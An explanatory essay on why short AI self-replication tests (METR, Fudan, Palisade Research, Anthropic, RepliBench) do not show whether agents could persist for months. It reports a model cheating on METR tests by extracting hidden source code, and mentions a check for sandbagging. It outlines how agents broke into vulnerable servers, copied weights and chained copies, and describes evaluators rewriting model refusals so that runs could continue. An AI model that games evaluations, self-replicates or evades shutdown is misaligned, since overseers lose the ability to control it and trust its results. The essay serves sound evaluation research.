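# Why short replication tests do not show whether AI agents can persist for months

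## What replication tests ask and what running for months adds

A replication test evaluates whether an AI agent can set up a working copy of itself, or complete the steps required to do so. One run of the test, called an episode, usually lasts minutes or hours. It starts from a state the evaluator has prepared and stops at an endpoint, often when the new copy answers a query. Persistence is the ability to keep running and pursuing a task over a stated calendar period, such as 90 days, without human upkeep. An agent could pass a replication test but stop running months later because a password expired or a service it relied on closed.

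### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own turns text into more text. Its abilities are stored in its weights, a large file of numbers that training produces. To act, it needs a program around it, called a harness or scaffolding. The harness sends the model a description of the goal and the available actions. The model writes its next action, and the harness carries it out, for instance by running a command on a computer. The harness then adds the result to the text the model reads at the next step, and the cycle repeats.

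In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue that any test result should be attributed to the whole configured system: the model, the harness, the environment, and whoever delegated the work. They count memory, retries and credential handling as part of the harness, and cite coding agents whose behaviour changed when engineers redesigned the commands available to them.

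Everything else an agent needs is outside its program. Running a large model takes computing power, usually from graphics processors (GPUs), which somebody has to own or rent. Renting them requires an account with a cloud provider, and the account requires an email address and a way to make recurring payments.

Copying an agent therefore requires obtaining a second machine, putting the weights on it, installing the harness and the software that runs the weights, passing on the keys and passwords the copy will need, and starting the loop. If the model runs on its developer's servers and the harness only sends requests there, the weights stay where they are and the "copy" is a second harness calling the same service. The original and the copy both stop if the developer withdraws that service.

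### Where the concern came from

The phrase that set the agenda was "autonomous replication and adaptation". Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined it at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. On their definition a system has this capability to the extent that it can do four things by itself:

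- make money, for example through freelance work or crime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its own weights and scaffolding on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

Only the third item mentions copying. An agent would have to keep earning and keep paying for computing power, and the fourth item is the "adaptation" half of the name, which later talk of "self-replication" tends to drop. The worry was about duration from the start. Kinniment and colleagues wanted to know what a system might accomplish with "years of runtime and thousands or millions of copies". They left out the ability of a model to steal its own weights so that the threshold would still be useful after a leak or theft. But their own tests were 12 short tasks, which they chose to be easier than the full ability.

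METR returned to the scenario in November 2024 with "The Rogue Replication Threat Model". In a later report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR described the threat as AI systems that can "acquire, maintain, and evade shutdown of the resources" they need to operate without humans. These three abilities need separate tests. A replication test mostly covers acquiring resources, and often only part of that, since evaluators commonly give the agent an account. Persistence is the ability to maintain the resources, and testing whether an agent can evade shutdown requires an opponent who tries to shut them down.

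In the same report, METR judged that OpenAI's agents were unlikely to be able to do all this at any point in the following six months. It based this on a projection of how long a software task the models could complete, and on its experience that agents tend to do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. The projection is given in hours and is easy to misread.

### Three lengths of time

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main authors, wrote in a note from METR (2026) that it is the amount of continuous human labour an AI can replace at a 50% success rate, not the length of time the AI can work independently. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of published scores, adds that agents are typically several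 times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

We need to distinguish how long a task would take a human, how long the agent takes to do it, and the calendar time over which something has to stay running.

A programming task might take a skilled person 16 hours, or two working days. (METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.) If an agent works four times as fast, it finishes in four hours and the episode ends. (METR gives no exact multiple, because it varies with the provider and the set-up.) Nobody has then observed the agent running for 16 hours, let alone for a month, which is 720 hours, or 180 times as long as the episode.

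Even a "one-month" time horizon would make little difference. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, so an agent working at the same assumed speed would finish it in under two days.

Compare a dull job, keeping a small website online for 90 days. The figures here are only illustrative.

| | 16-hour programming task | Small website, 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Human working time | 16 hours | about 3 hours, in scattered visits |
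| Agent's working time | about 4 hours | under 1 hour |
| Time something must stay running | about 4 hours | 2,160 hours |

Maintaining the website is the easier job by the usual measure, since no single maintenance visit is hard. It is difficult for an agent because the visits fall on days when something has gone wrong, and the agent has to be available then, with working credentials and some memory of how it set up the site.

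Completing many short tasks in a row does not show that an agent can persist for months. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems are independent. Three months of upkeep cannot be divided this way if a shortcut in the first week causes a failure in the tenth. Zhu and Cai make the same distinction about safety, treating human completion time as a proxy for a task's complexity, not as a measure of how long an agent can safely go unattended.

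### What changes while an agent runs

An upstream change is a change in software, services, credentials, prices or rules that the agent depends on but does not control. Most are routine, and many take effect on a published date.

A script that works today can fail later because somebody else changes a rule it depends on. For example, a website proves its identity to browsers with a certificate, and browsers warn visitors away once the certificate expires. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, gives them a default life of 90 days, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. Industry rules will cap all such certificates at 47 days from March 2029. Before then, Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* sets a default of 64 days from 10 February 2027 and 45 days from 16 February 2028. If an agent writes a script that renews its certificate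 every 60 days, the script will still have four days to spare after the first change. After the second, each certificate will expire 15 days before the script replaces it.

Over months of running, an agent may lose interfaces it depends on. OpenAI lists GPT-5 for shutdown on 11 December 2026, six months after giving notice, and set 30 November 2026 as the end date for a feature that let developers store prompts on its servers. It normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, but may give only about two weeks for preview models. An agent that calls GPT-5 over the internet would lose its own model in the shutdown. OpenAI sends warnings by email and posts them in its documentation, so the agent or someone else must read them. The agent must then switch to a replacement before the shutdown, because it needs a working model to make the switch.

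Programs depend on other software, which changes over time. On 8 February 2026, a new version of Setuptools, a widely used tool for packaging Python programs, removed a component called pkg_resources, as Setuptools' *History* records. By the next day, Michael (2026), writing on a mailing list of the cloud-software project OpenStack, had noticed that the release broke a number of the project's builds. Fedora Project's *Setuptools 82+* estimated that about 130 packages in the development version of that Linux system would fail to build. A machine that already had the old version could keep working, but setting up a copy requires a fresh installation, which could fail if it fetched the newest version.

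GPU prices also change. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out reserved blocks of GPU time and regularly updates the prices with supply and demand, according to its page *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. In January 2026, the price of one type of GPU machine rose from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions, without a separate announcement, according to Techzine's *AWS increases EC2 Capacity Block prices by 15 percent*. That raised the cost of 30 days' continuous use from about $24,900 to about $28,700, so an agent that had been earning just enough to cover the old bill would be about $3,700 short. The Miami Herald reported a further rise of about 20% on some of these reservations from 1 July.

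Hardware also breaks. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) analysed two and a half years of errors on Delta, a computing system with 1,168 GPUs. Each machine was available 99.5% of the time, which averages out at seven minutes of downtime a day. At that rate, a machine would be down for nearly 11 hours over 90 days. But the downtime is uneven, and after one fault a machine was out of use for 23 hours. Some of these faults require a reboot, which stops the agent unless something on the machine or elsewhere restarts it.

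### Removal by defenders, and decay from within

Those events happen regardless of what the agent does. The certificate rules apply to everyone, and AWS did not raise its prices to remove anyone. But a cloud provider that closes an account for fraud is deliberately responding to what the agent is doing, and it can act again if the agent comes back. METR's Codex-Max report treats avoiding such removal as a separate and harder demand. It expects that an agent trying to avoid detection by law enforcement or fraud-prevention teams would need to carry out far more complex operations far more reliably.

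An agent that can cope with upstream changes can't necessarily avoid removal, or vice versa. It might keep working through a year of software updates and still be easy for its cloud provider to switch off. Even if no defender notices an agent, it might stop in week seven because an invoice went unpaid. An evaluator can build a test of upstream change largely from public schedules like the ones above, but a test of removal needs people or other programs to act as the defender.

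A third source of failure is the agent's own state. Kinniment and colleagues saw early forms of this in 2023. When the record of a run grew longer than the model could read at once, their simplest harness dropped the earliest actions. Agents lost track of credentials, or left them out of messages to the sub-agents that needed them. One agent, whose task was to make its harness restart automatically after any crash, issued a command that would have killed the agent itself if the harness had been running on that machine. That was a mistake rather than decay, but it also came from the agent itself. The failure rates of those models are a poor guide to current ones, but an agent that runs for months will still produce more history than it can reread, so it has to depend on its notes.

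An agent needs more than good notes to persist for months. Zhu and Cai warn against lumping together conversation context, longer-term memory, a task record that the agent can resume, learned skills and lasting authority. For example, an agent may remember which account it uses but hold a key that stopped working last week.

In practice, the causes of failure are hard to distinguish. A rejected login could mean an expired key, a ban, or an agent that has mixed up two passwords. Kinniment and colleagues found that their agents often misdiagnosed such failures, for instance by deciding that credentials were invalid when a piece of software was missing. An evaluator who records only that the agent stopped cannot tell afterwards which of these causes was responsible.

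### What fits into a few hours

Which of these can an episode of a few hours contain?

Some internal decay can occur during an afternoon-long test because it depends on how much the agent does rather than on how much time passes. A busy agent may produce enough text in an afternoon to push its early steps out of the model's context window. Removal could also occur during the test if a defender reacts quickly enough.

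A short test is unlikely to include upstream changes. If an agent renews a certificate every 60 days, a random four-hour window has about one chance in 360 of including a renewal. Test episodes don't start at random moments, though, because the evaluator prepares the starting state with a new certificate and an account in credit. Let's Encrypt's optional six-day certificates would need renewal within the week, but still not within four hours. The price of a reserved GPU block cannot change during the episode, since AWS charges for the whole reservation in advance.

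A broken dependency is the most likely of the five to appear in a replication test, because setting up a copy means installing software. But the test would have to happen to fall between the bad release and the fix, and evaluators would probably record the result as a failure to install.

Hardware can fail at any time, but an evaluator may exclude those failures from the results. METR reports that its time-horizon evaluations often need restarts because the infrastructure that runs the tasks breaks. Restarting is sensible when the aim is to measure how hard a problem a model can solve. In a test of persistence, though, the agent would have to survive such failures itself, and a restart would count as human help.

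## Find out what a replication test measured and when it stopped

Evaluators decide what to prepare, when to stop and which failures to count. A headline such as "AI can now copy itself" leaves those choices out, and two tests behind the same headline may have measured quite different things. To interpret a replication result, find out:

- what the evaluator had ready before the episode began (the starting state);
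- how long the episode lasted;
- which event ended it and counted as success (the endpoint);
- what the evaluator held fixed throughout.

A test's setup, length and success criterion show what the agent did not have to do. If the evaluator opens the cloud account, the agent doesn't have to pass identity checks or pay the first bill. If the episode lasts an hour, a key that works for one day is enough. If the copy only has to answer one query, it passes even if it crashes on the second. And if the evaluator wipes the machines before every attempt, damage the agent does in one attempt doesn't carry over to the next.

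A short test can still be useful. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can install itself has good reason to supply the account, because if the sign-up failed, the test wouldn't show whether the model could do the installation. But it is a mistake to read the result as evidence about whether the model can persist for months.

### Early tests supplied the access

Evaluators can give an agent resources it would otherwise have to obtain itself. In METR's 2023 tests, Kinniment and colleagues tried four agents, three built on GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, on 12 tasks, for 48 runs in all. The task closest to replication was to install GPT-J, a freely available model, on a rented Amazon server and confirm that it could produce text. METR provided the Amazon account. The agents often failed to create accounts with services such as email providers, so METR gave them working credentials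 for most tasks to test the other steps.

The runs had no standard length. Each run ended when the agent returned an answer or clearly would not, for instance because it was stuck in a loop. A human then graded the result as complete, partially complete or not complete. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

A human overseer also watched each run and sometimes stepped in. Overseers simulated the results of actions that might have affected real people, and they worked around faults in METR's browsing tool. When a model refused a step, they rewrote the refusal into a statement of willingness and let the model continue. In one run they did this ten times, for about 6% of the agent's actions. This suited METR's aim, which was to measure ability and not inclination. In a test of persistence, each rewrite would be an intervention, because an agent that refuses a step in week three with nobody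 there to overrule it has stopped.

Two years later, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole copying process from start to finish. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves. Each system had ten attempts and was counted among the 11 if it succeeded at least once. The two best systems each succeeded seven times.

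The agent started in a container, an isolated compartment that behaves much like a separate computer. The agent's weights and program files were on the container's disk, and its instructions included the address and passkey for a local login server. When the agent logged in, the server opened a second container with a graphics processor, and the agent had to move itself there. Pan and colleagues call this step "resource acquisition", but the agent did not have to find or pay for anything. The login server issued a token with an expiry time, as a real cloud provider would, but the agent needed the token only to get the second container started.

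The time limit was two hours for models above 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and 40 minutes for smaller ones. Pan and colleagues based these limits mainly on how long the files take to transfer. They also compare the limit to the time before a human supervisor notices that the AI is escaping. A trial succeeded if, at the end, the model and its harness were running in the second container and the copy responded to a tester's greeting. The researchers then deleted both containers and started a new one for the next trial, so a successful copy ran only for the short time that the greeting and cleanup took.

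Pan and colleagues deliberately left necessary packages off the list of software to install, so the agent had to notice what was missing and add it. In further trials, they had agents copy themselves onto machines with incomplete tools, restricted network access or too little disk space, and some of those attempts also succeeded. These tests don't show what happens when something that worked last month stops working, because every obstacle was there when the agent arrived and the agent was already busy installing software.

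### Palisade's test and its endpoint

In both of these tests, the evaluators gave the agent the target machine or an account to rent one. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research instead gave an agent the address of a server running a deliberately vulnerable web application. The agent had to break in, copy a model and a harness to the server, and get the model running there. The team tracked eight milestones, four for breaking in and four for copying. They counted a run as a success once the replica answered requests, regardless of what happened to it afterwards.

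Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, succeeded in 29 of the 36 runs (81%) in which it did not refuse the task. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36. GPT-5.4 refused the task in 46 other runs, so it produced a working replica in only 15% of all its runs, compared with 72% for Opus 4.6. The rates that exclude refusals measure what a model can do if it tries, so they are the wrong rates for forecasting what it will do when asked.

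The milestone counts also show how much the choice of endpoint matters. They leave out refusals.

| Model doing the copying | Runs | Weights copied | Model server started | Replica answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 34 | 29 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 29 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 27 | 16 | 16 |

If Air and colleagues had stopped one step earlier and counted a run as a success once the agent had started the model server, Opus 4.5 would have scored 70%. They waited for an answer, and it scored 16%. GPT-5.4 would have scored the same either way. So a later endpoint can cut a score drastically or leave it unchanged, and you can't tell which from the earlier score. For the same reason, the 81% for Opus 4.6 doesn't show how many of those 29 replicas would still be answering after a reboot or the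 next week.

Opus 4.6 copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model that anybody can download, because Anthropic doesn't release Opus's own weights. Opus did the difficult work from Anthropic's servers, while the replica running on the target was a different, weaker model. Pan and colleagues had mainly chosen open-weight models to avoid this problem. In Palisade's experiment, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy of itself in 9 of 47 runs that it did not refuse, and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B did so in 16 of 48. These rates are lower than Opus's, but they are the ones that measure self-replication in the strict sense.

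Air and colleagues found that when runs failed after getting as far as handing the copying over to a second agent, the usual causes were file transfers that timed out and a context window that overflowed, "rather than capability limits". That distinction is wrong for judging persistence, though it may be fair for their purposes, since a better harness could fix both problems. An agent that loses its place when its history gets too long has the kind of internal decay that would worry an evaluator over 90 days, and here it appeared within hours. Palisade's use of a second agent worked around this problem, since the new agent began with an empty context.

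The target machines had none of the defences that real ones would have, such as web application firewalls or intrusion detection. Each machine had one weakness that was easy to exploit, and the agent knew the machine's address. Air and colleagues did not test whether an agent could find machines on the open internet that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with graphics processors. They think finding such machines is probably the main bottleneck for replication outside the laboratory.

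The headline figure means that in 29 of the 36 runs that Opus 4.6 did not refuse, it broke into a prepared, undefended machine and got a different model to answer a query there. Air and colleagues put the time for each replication at 30 to 60 minutes.

### A chain of three copies in 2 hours 41 minutes

Palisade's most striking result looks closer to persistence. The team rented four machines from cloud providers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on one with a single prompt. The agent broke into a second machine, copied its own weights, harness and instructions there, and launched the copy, which did the same to a third. The process produced three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. The experimenters then ended the run, although the last replica was working and, according to Air and colleagues, could have attacked more targets.

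The chain had not died when observation stopped after 2 hours 41 minutes, so that figure is not its lifespan. If the three steps took about equal time, the oldest copy had been running for less than two hours and the youngest had barely started. Ninety days is about 800 times as long as the whole run. The test also followed only one chain, so it shows that this can happen but gives no success rate.

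Palisade's other chain experiments, which used a different model, give an idea of the success rate. After a successful copy, the experimenters saved an image of the machine and later used it as the starting point for many attempts at the next step. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, again without refusals. If each copy had only one attempt and nobody reloaded a saved image, those rates would multiply to about one complete chain in a thousand. A real copy might try again after failing, but in these experiments the experimenters provided the retries by restoring a clean state.

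Air and colleagues argue that a replica carries its own weights, "so it has no external dependencies once the transfer completes". The model no longer needs anyone else's server to produce text, but it still depends on a machine that someone has to pay for. Palisade had rented all four machines. At the $1 to $2 an hour that Air and colleagues quote for a single A100 graphics processor, running one copy of Qwen3.6-27B for 90 days would cost between $2,160 and $4,320. If a copy runs on a stolen machine, the owner gets the bill and has a reason to investigate.

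No one tried to remove the copies, either. Air and colleagues point out that a new copy every 30 to 60 minutes is faster than people can respond by hand, and they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. But 10 days is about 90 times as long as the chain ran, so by that figure the experiment ended long before a typical company would have noticed the intrusion. It therefore can't show whether the copies would have survived being discovered.

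### Anthropic's eight machines

Palisade's copies needed data-centre hardware. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic asked whether cheap household devices would be enough in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They suggested that small models "may be months away" from being able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes.

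The researchers' main test used eight cloud machines set up to imitate Android devices, on a network closed off from the internet. They planted an agent on one machine and told it to spread. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed all the steps. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. In the other trial it reached seven, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Smaller models could do individual steps but not the full sequence.

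GLM-5.2 directed the copying from a separate server because the imitation devices were too small to run it, as The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains. Instead of itself, it installed the harness and a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on those devices, and started the next generation once the small model was running.

Zhou and Freeman warn that a replicator on household devices would be hard to stop because there would be no central point to shut off. They are describing a future replicator whose weights are all on the devices. In their test, the most important part was on the directing server, which the researchers maintained. If that server had gone down, each machine would still have had a small model able to answer queries, but the spreading would probably have stopped because models of that size could not manage the whole process.

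Access was also easy because the devices had an open port that required no login. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and chief executive of the software company CIQ, wrote on X that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents had explicit orders to spread, and that the experimenters had "deliberately left" access unauthenticated. Nolan reports that, in Kurtzer's view, the researchers had set the experiment up to work and the result still did not support the headline.

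Zhou and Freeman had already conceded part of this in the post. They describe their evaluations as simplified, and because of the missing login they treat the result as an upper bound on real-world success. Kurtzer's complaint about orders to spread seems weaker to me than his other points, because the experiment tested whether a model could replicate, not whether it would choose to.

The use of test software to launch the agent means only that the researchers did not study how such an agent would first get loose. His doubt about the headline is better founded, because the model that did the copying never moved.

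Zhou and Freeman also roughly estimate that a small model should match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. That would remove the need for a separate server, but the test would still cover the same short period.

Another demonstration suggests how slowly replication might run on household hardware. The researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes at about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter model across them, doing the installation themselves. The model produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, or about 34,000 a day. If setting up one copy took 100,000 tokens of output, an invented figure, the boxes would need about three days. At that speed, even a replication test would require some persistence. If the agent depended on a credential that had to be renewed every 60 days, there would be a one-in-20 chance of the renewal falling due during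 a single copy. Zhou and Freeman expect such copies to double in number only every few days. But a doubling time, like the growth simulator that Palisade published, describes how fast copies multiply, not how long each one lasts.

### Notes left for later copies

One of Anthropic's experiments is relevant to how an agent might keep going. Agents had to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware. When one got stuck, the harness started a new agent and gave it the old one's error logs, debugging notes and record of what it had tried. 量子位 reports that the researchers ran six generations of Qwen3.5-9B this way. The first generation succeeded 45% of the time, and later ones between 61% and 84%. Letting the small model consult Claude Opus 4.8 did not help, because the small model could not formulate useful questions when it was stuck.

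An agent that runs for months has to rely on notes, so it is worrying that even a small model can write notes that its successors can use. But six generations are six rounds of attempts at the same kind of job, and they don't correspond to any particular length of time. Notes on how to install a program are most useful while the program stays the same. A note that recommends a certain version of a package may save the next agent an hour in March but mislead it in June, after the package has changed. To find out whether notes help agents deal with such changes, an evaluator would have to change something between generations.

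The harness also did part of the work that persistence requires. It detected that an agent was stuck, started a replacement and gave it the notes. An agent alone on a machine would need another program there to do this, and that program would have to keep running too.

### Scores that rise from year to year

Many readers will see replication results presented as a trend. Measured self-replication capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which Air and colleagues cite. The report comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The Institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously in its evaluations. Palisade's own figures rose from 6% for Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6. An outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* called this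 rise the part that is "genuinely new".

The rise shows real progress on the task measured, and Palisade's rates are probably too low for current models because the newest ones it tested date from the spring of 2026. A rising score on a fixed test means that more runs reach the same endpoint, so the score can go from 5% to 100% without any replica having to run overnight. Opus 4.6 got more replicas to respond than Opus 4 did, but nobody left either model's replicas running to see which lasted longer.

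RepliBench, a set of replication tests from 2025, covers four areas: obtaining resources, getting weights out, deploying them on computers, and persisting. Air and colleagues report that it scores these abilities separately, never in one continuous run, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of its 20 groups of tasks. These scores use pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds only once in 14 independent attempts has a pass@10 of about 52%. This measure is useful for detecting a dangerous ability early, since an attacker may be able to try ten times. But it is a poor guide to upkeep, because an agent that fails nine renewals out of ten may no longer be running by the tenth. Although one of the four areas is called "persisting", the name doesn't establish that anything stayed running for longer than an episode.

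None of the endpoints in the table below requires a copy to be working the next day.

| Test | Ready beforehand | When it stopped | What counted as success | Held fixed or looked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues, 12 tasks | Accounts for most tasks | When the agent answered or got stuck | Human grading against each task's criteria | Overseers rewrote refusals and worked around tool faults |
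| Pan and colleagues | Passkey and a target with a graphics processor | After 40 minutes or 2 hours at most | Copy responded to a greeting | Researchers rebuilt the containers for every trial |
| Air and colleagues, single copy | Vulnerable target at a known address | Once the replica answered; 30 to 60 minutes per copy | Replica answered requests | One easy weakness, no defences |
| Air and colleagues, chain | Four rented machines, three of them vulnerable | After 2 hours 41 minutes, when the experimenters ended it | Each copy produced and launched the next | Same prompt at each step, no defender |
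| Zhou and Freeman, network | Eight imitation devices with no login | After five trials, scored by machines reached | Small model running on each machine | Directing model on a separate server |
| Zhou and Freeman, notes | Harness that restarts stuck agents and passes on notes | After six generations | Model running on unfamiliar hardware | Same kind of set-up task each time |

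## Check whether hours-long tasks already settle the question

The best argument for short tests is that upkeep involves little work. Over 90 days, an agent spends most of its time waiting or doing its ordinary job. Now and then it has to renew a certificate, switch to a new model before the old one is shut down, or work out which package update broke its installation. Each would take a person minutes or hours, so an evaluator can set them all as tasks this week. If the agent fails them, the evaluator knows, without running a months-long test, that it can't keep itself running for months.

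Current models can be very good at such repairs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade inside the company that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag that caused the crashes, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says the work would normally take two to three days.

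### Why a failure tells you more than a success

Suppose an agent cannot last 90 days without making a certain repair. Its chance of persisting then can't be higher than its chance of completing the repair:

P(persists for 90 days) ≤ P(completes the repair)

If the agent manages the repair 5% of the time, counting all the retries it would get in practice, its chance of persisting is at most 5%. The evaluator learns almost nothing from a 99% success rate, because the chance of persisting could still be anything from 0 to 99%. Adding more repairs to the test can only lower this upper limit. To set a lower limit, the evaluator would need a complete list of what the agent must do to persist for 90 days, which nobody has.

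So short tests can only rule persistence out, and even that assumes the agent actually needs the repair and can't do it.

An agent can sometimes avoid a repair by keeping the old version of a package or paying a hosting company that renews certificates automatically. It can also retry a failed repair, which helps if the failure was bad luck but not if the agent can't do the task. METR saw both kinds of failure when it tested GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An average success rate over many tasks doesn't show this difference, so evaluators should have the agent attempt each important repair several times.

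### Failures that come from the test

A model can also fail because of poor elicitation, meaning that the evaluator chose an unsuitable harness, allowed too little computing time or gave unclear instructions. In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in METR's own harness. The estimate was under an hour in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, though on a slightly different set of tasks. An evaluator who had tried only Codex would have underestimated the model's time horizon by a factor of nearly three.

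METR checked for several other problems of this kind. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million, so a larger budget would probably not have helped much. It read failed runs, found seven faulty tasks, and estimated 3 hours 28 minutes without them. It found no sign of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in 81 transcripts, but that check is weak because METR expected the model to recognise its tests easily. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance that the company had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

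A refusal, like the many that GPT-5.4 gave in Palisade's test, isn't proof of inability either.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR pays skilled people to attempt its tasks and, for most tasks, averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

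For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, h was 2 hours 42 minutes and the 80% horizon was about half an hour, which makes k about 0.8. On the same curve, the model has roughly a 16% chance of completing a 20-hour task, so an agent can sometimes complete tasks longer than its time horizon.

The time a person needs is also a poor guide to how hard some short repairs are for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Much routine upkeep falls in that range, so if a repair takes a person 25 minutes, you still know little about whether an agent will manage it. It's better to test the agent on the repair itself.

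### Why METR judged 20 hours too little in 2025

METR used time horizons to rule out rogue replication in its 2025 reports on GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Because a result for today's model soon goes out of date, METR projected six months ahead. It combined its estimate for Codex-Max with the past growth of OpenAI's models, and assumed that OpenAI might have had equally capable models internally 60 days earlier. It took a value near the top of the resulting range as the worst case, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that most projection methods would give less than 20 hours, and asked whether even 20 hours would be enough for rogue replication.

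METR judged that it would not. An agent at that level would probably still fail more than half the time on tasks that take an expert over 20 hours. One of METR's hypothetical examples was "Setting up LLM inference that is robust to hardware failures", which is close to what an agent hosting its own model would need to do. METR expected the agent to succeed 80% of the time only on tasks about a quarter as long, or around five hours. It had also seen agents solve hour-long coding problems and then make catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

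This is a sensible use of a short test. METR treats benchmark scores as a rough upper bound on what agents can do in messier settings, so an agent that falls short on tidy tasks is unlikely to do better there. But 20 hours was the upper end of the projection, and METR did not derive it from what replication requires. The report doesn't give a horizon that would be enough, so passing 20 hours only means that this particular argument no longer applies to the agent.

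### Models reach the top of the scale

Some agents may have outgrown it within months. By May 2026, METR had put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, already above the worst case projected for OpenAI's models. (Anthropic writes that the model "could work for 'at least' 16 hours", but the figure is human working time.)

A model's time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success drops to one half. It is hard to estimate at this level because the estimate depends on having tasks that the model often fails. If the model passes nearly every task in the test, its horizon is somewhere beyond the data. Understanding AI points out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 came with a range of 5 to 66 hours.

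Errors in the human times add to the uncertainty. A note from METR (2026) suggests that correcting for them might lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, with a possible range of zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, which matters for forecasts, hardly changed, but a rule-out depends on the length of the horizon. With an error of that size, METR's worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes could really have been about 31 hours.

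METR's newest relevant pre-deployment evaluation shows how far the method has weakened. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated.

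| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The first row is probably the most relevant to upkeep, because an agent can't renew a certificate by stealing the answer to a test. But ruling out a capability requires the highest value that the data allow, and even the first row reaches 40 hours, twice the 2025 bound. METR instead relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research, and it reached no conclusion about rogue replication.

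The closest 2026 equivalent to the old verdict is METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. It drew on several benchmarks, open-ended challenges and information from the companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents were plausibly able to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it robust against a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months. These judgements are about deployments that a company is determined to remove, so they don't settle how long one would last if nobody was looking for it.

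METR updated its time-horizon measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That is around 40 hours, so the argument METR made in 2025 no longer excludes the best models.

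### What MirrorCode adds

Longer tasks can extend the scale. MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR developed with the research group Epoch AI, asks a model to rebuild one of 25 existing programs without human help or access to the program's source code. The new version must reproduce the original's output, including on tests that the model never sees. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest programs would take an engineer weeks to months.

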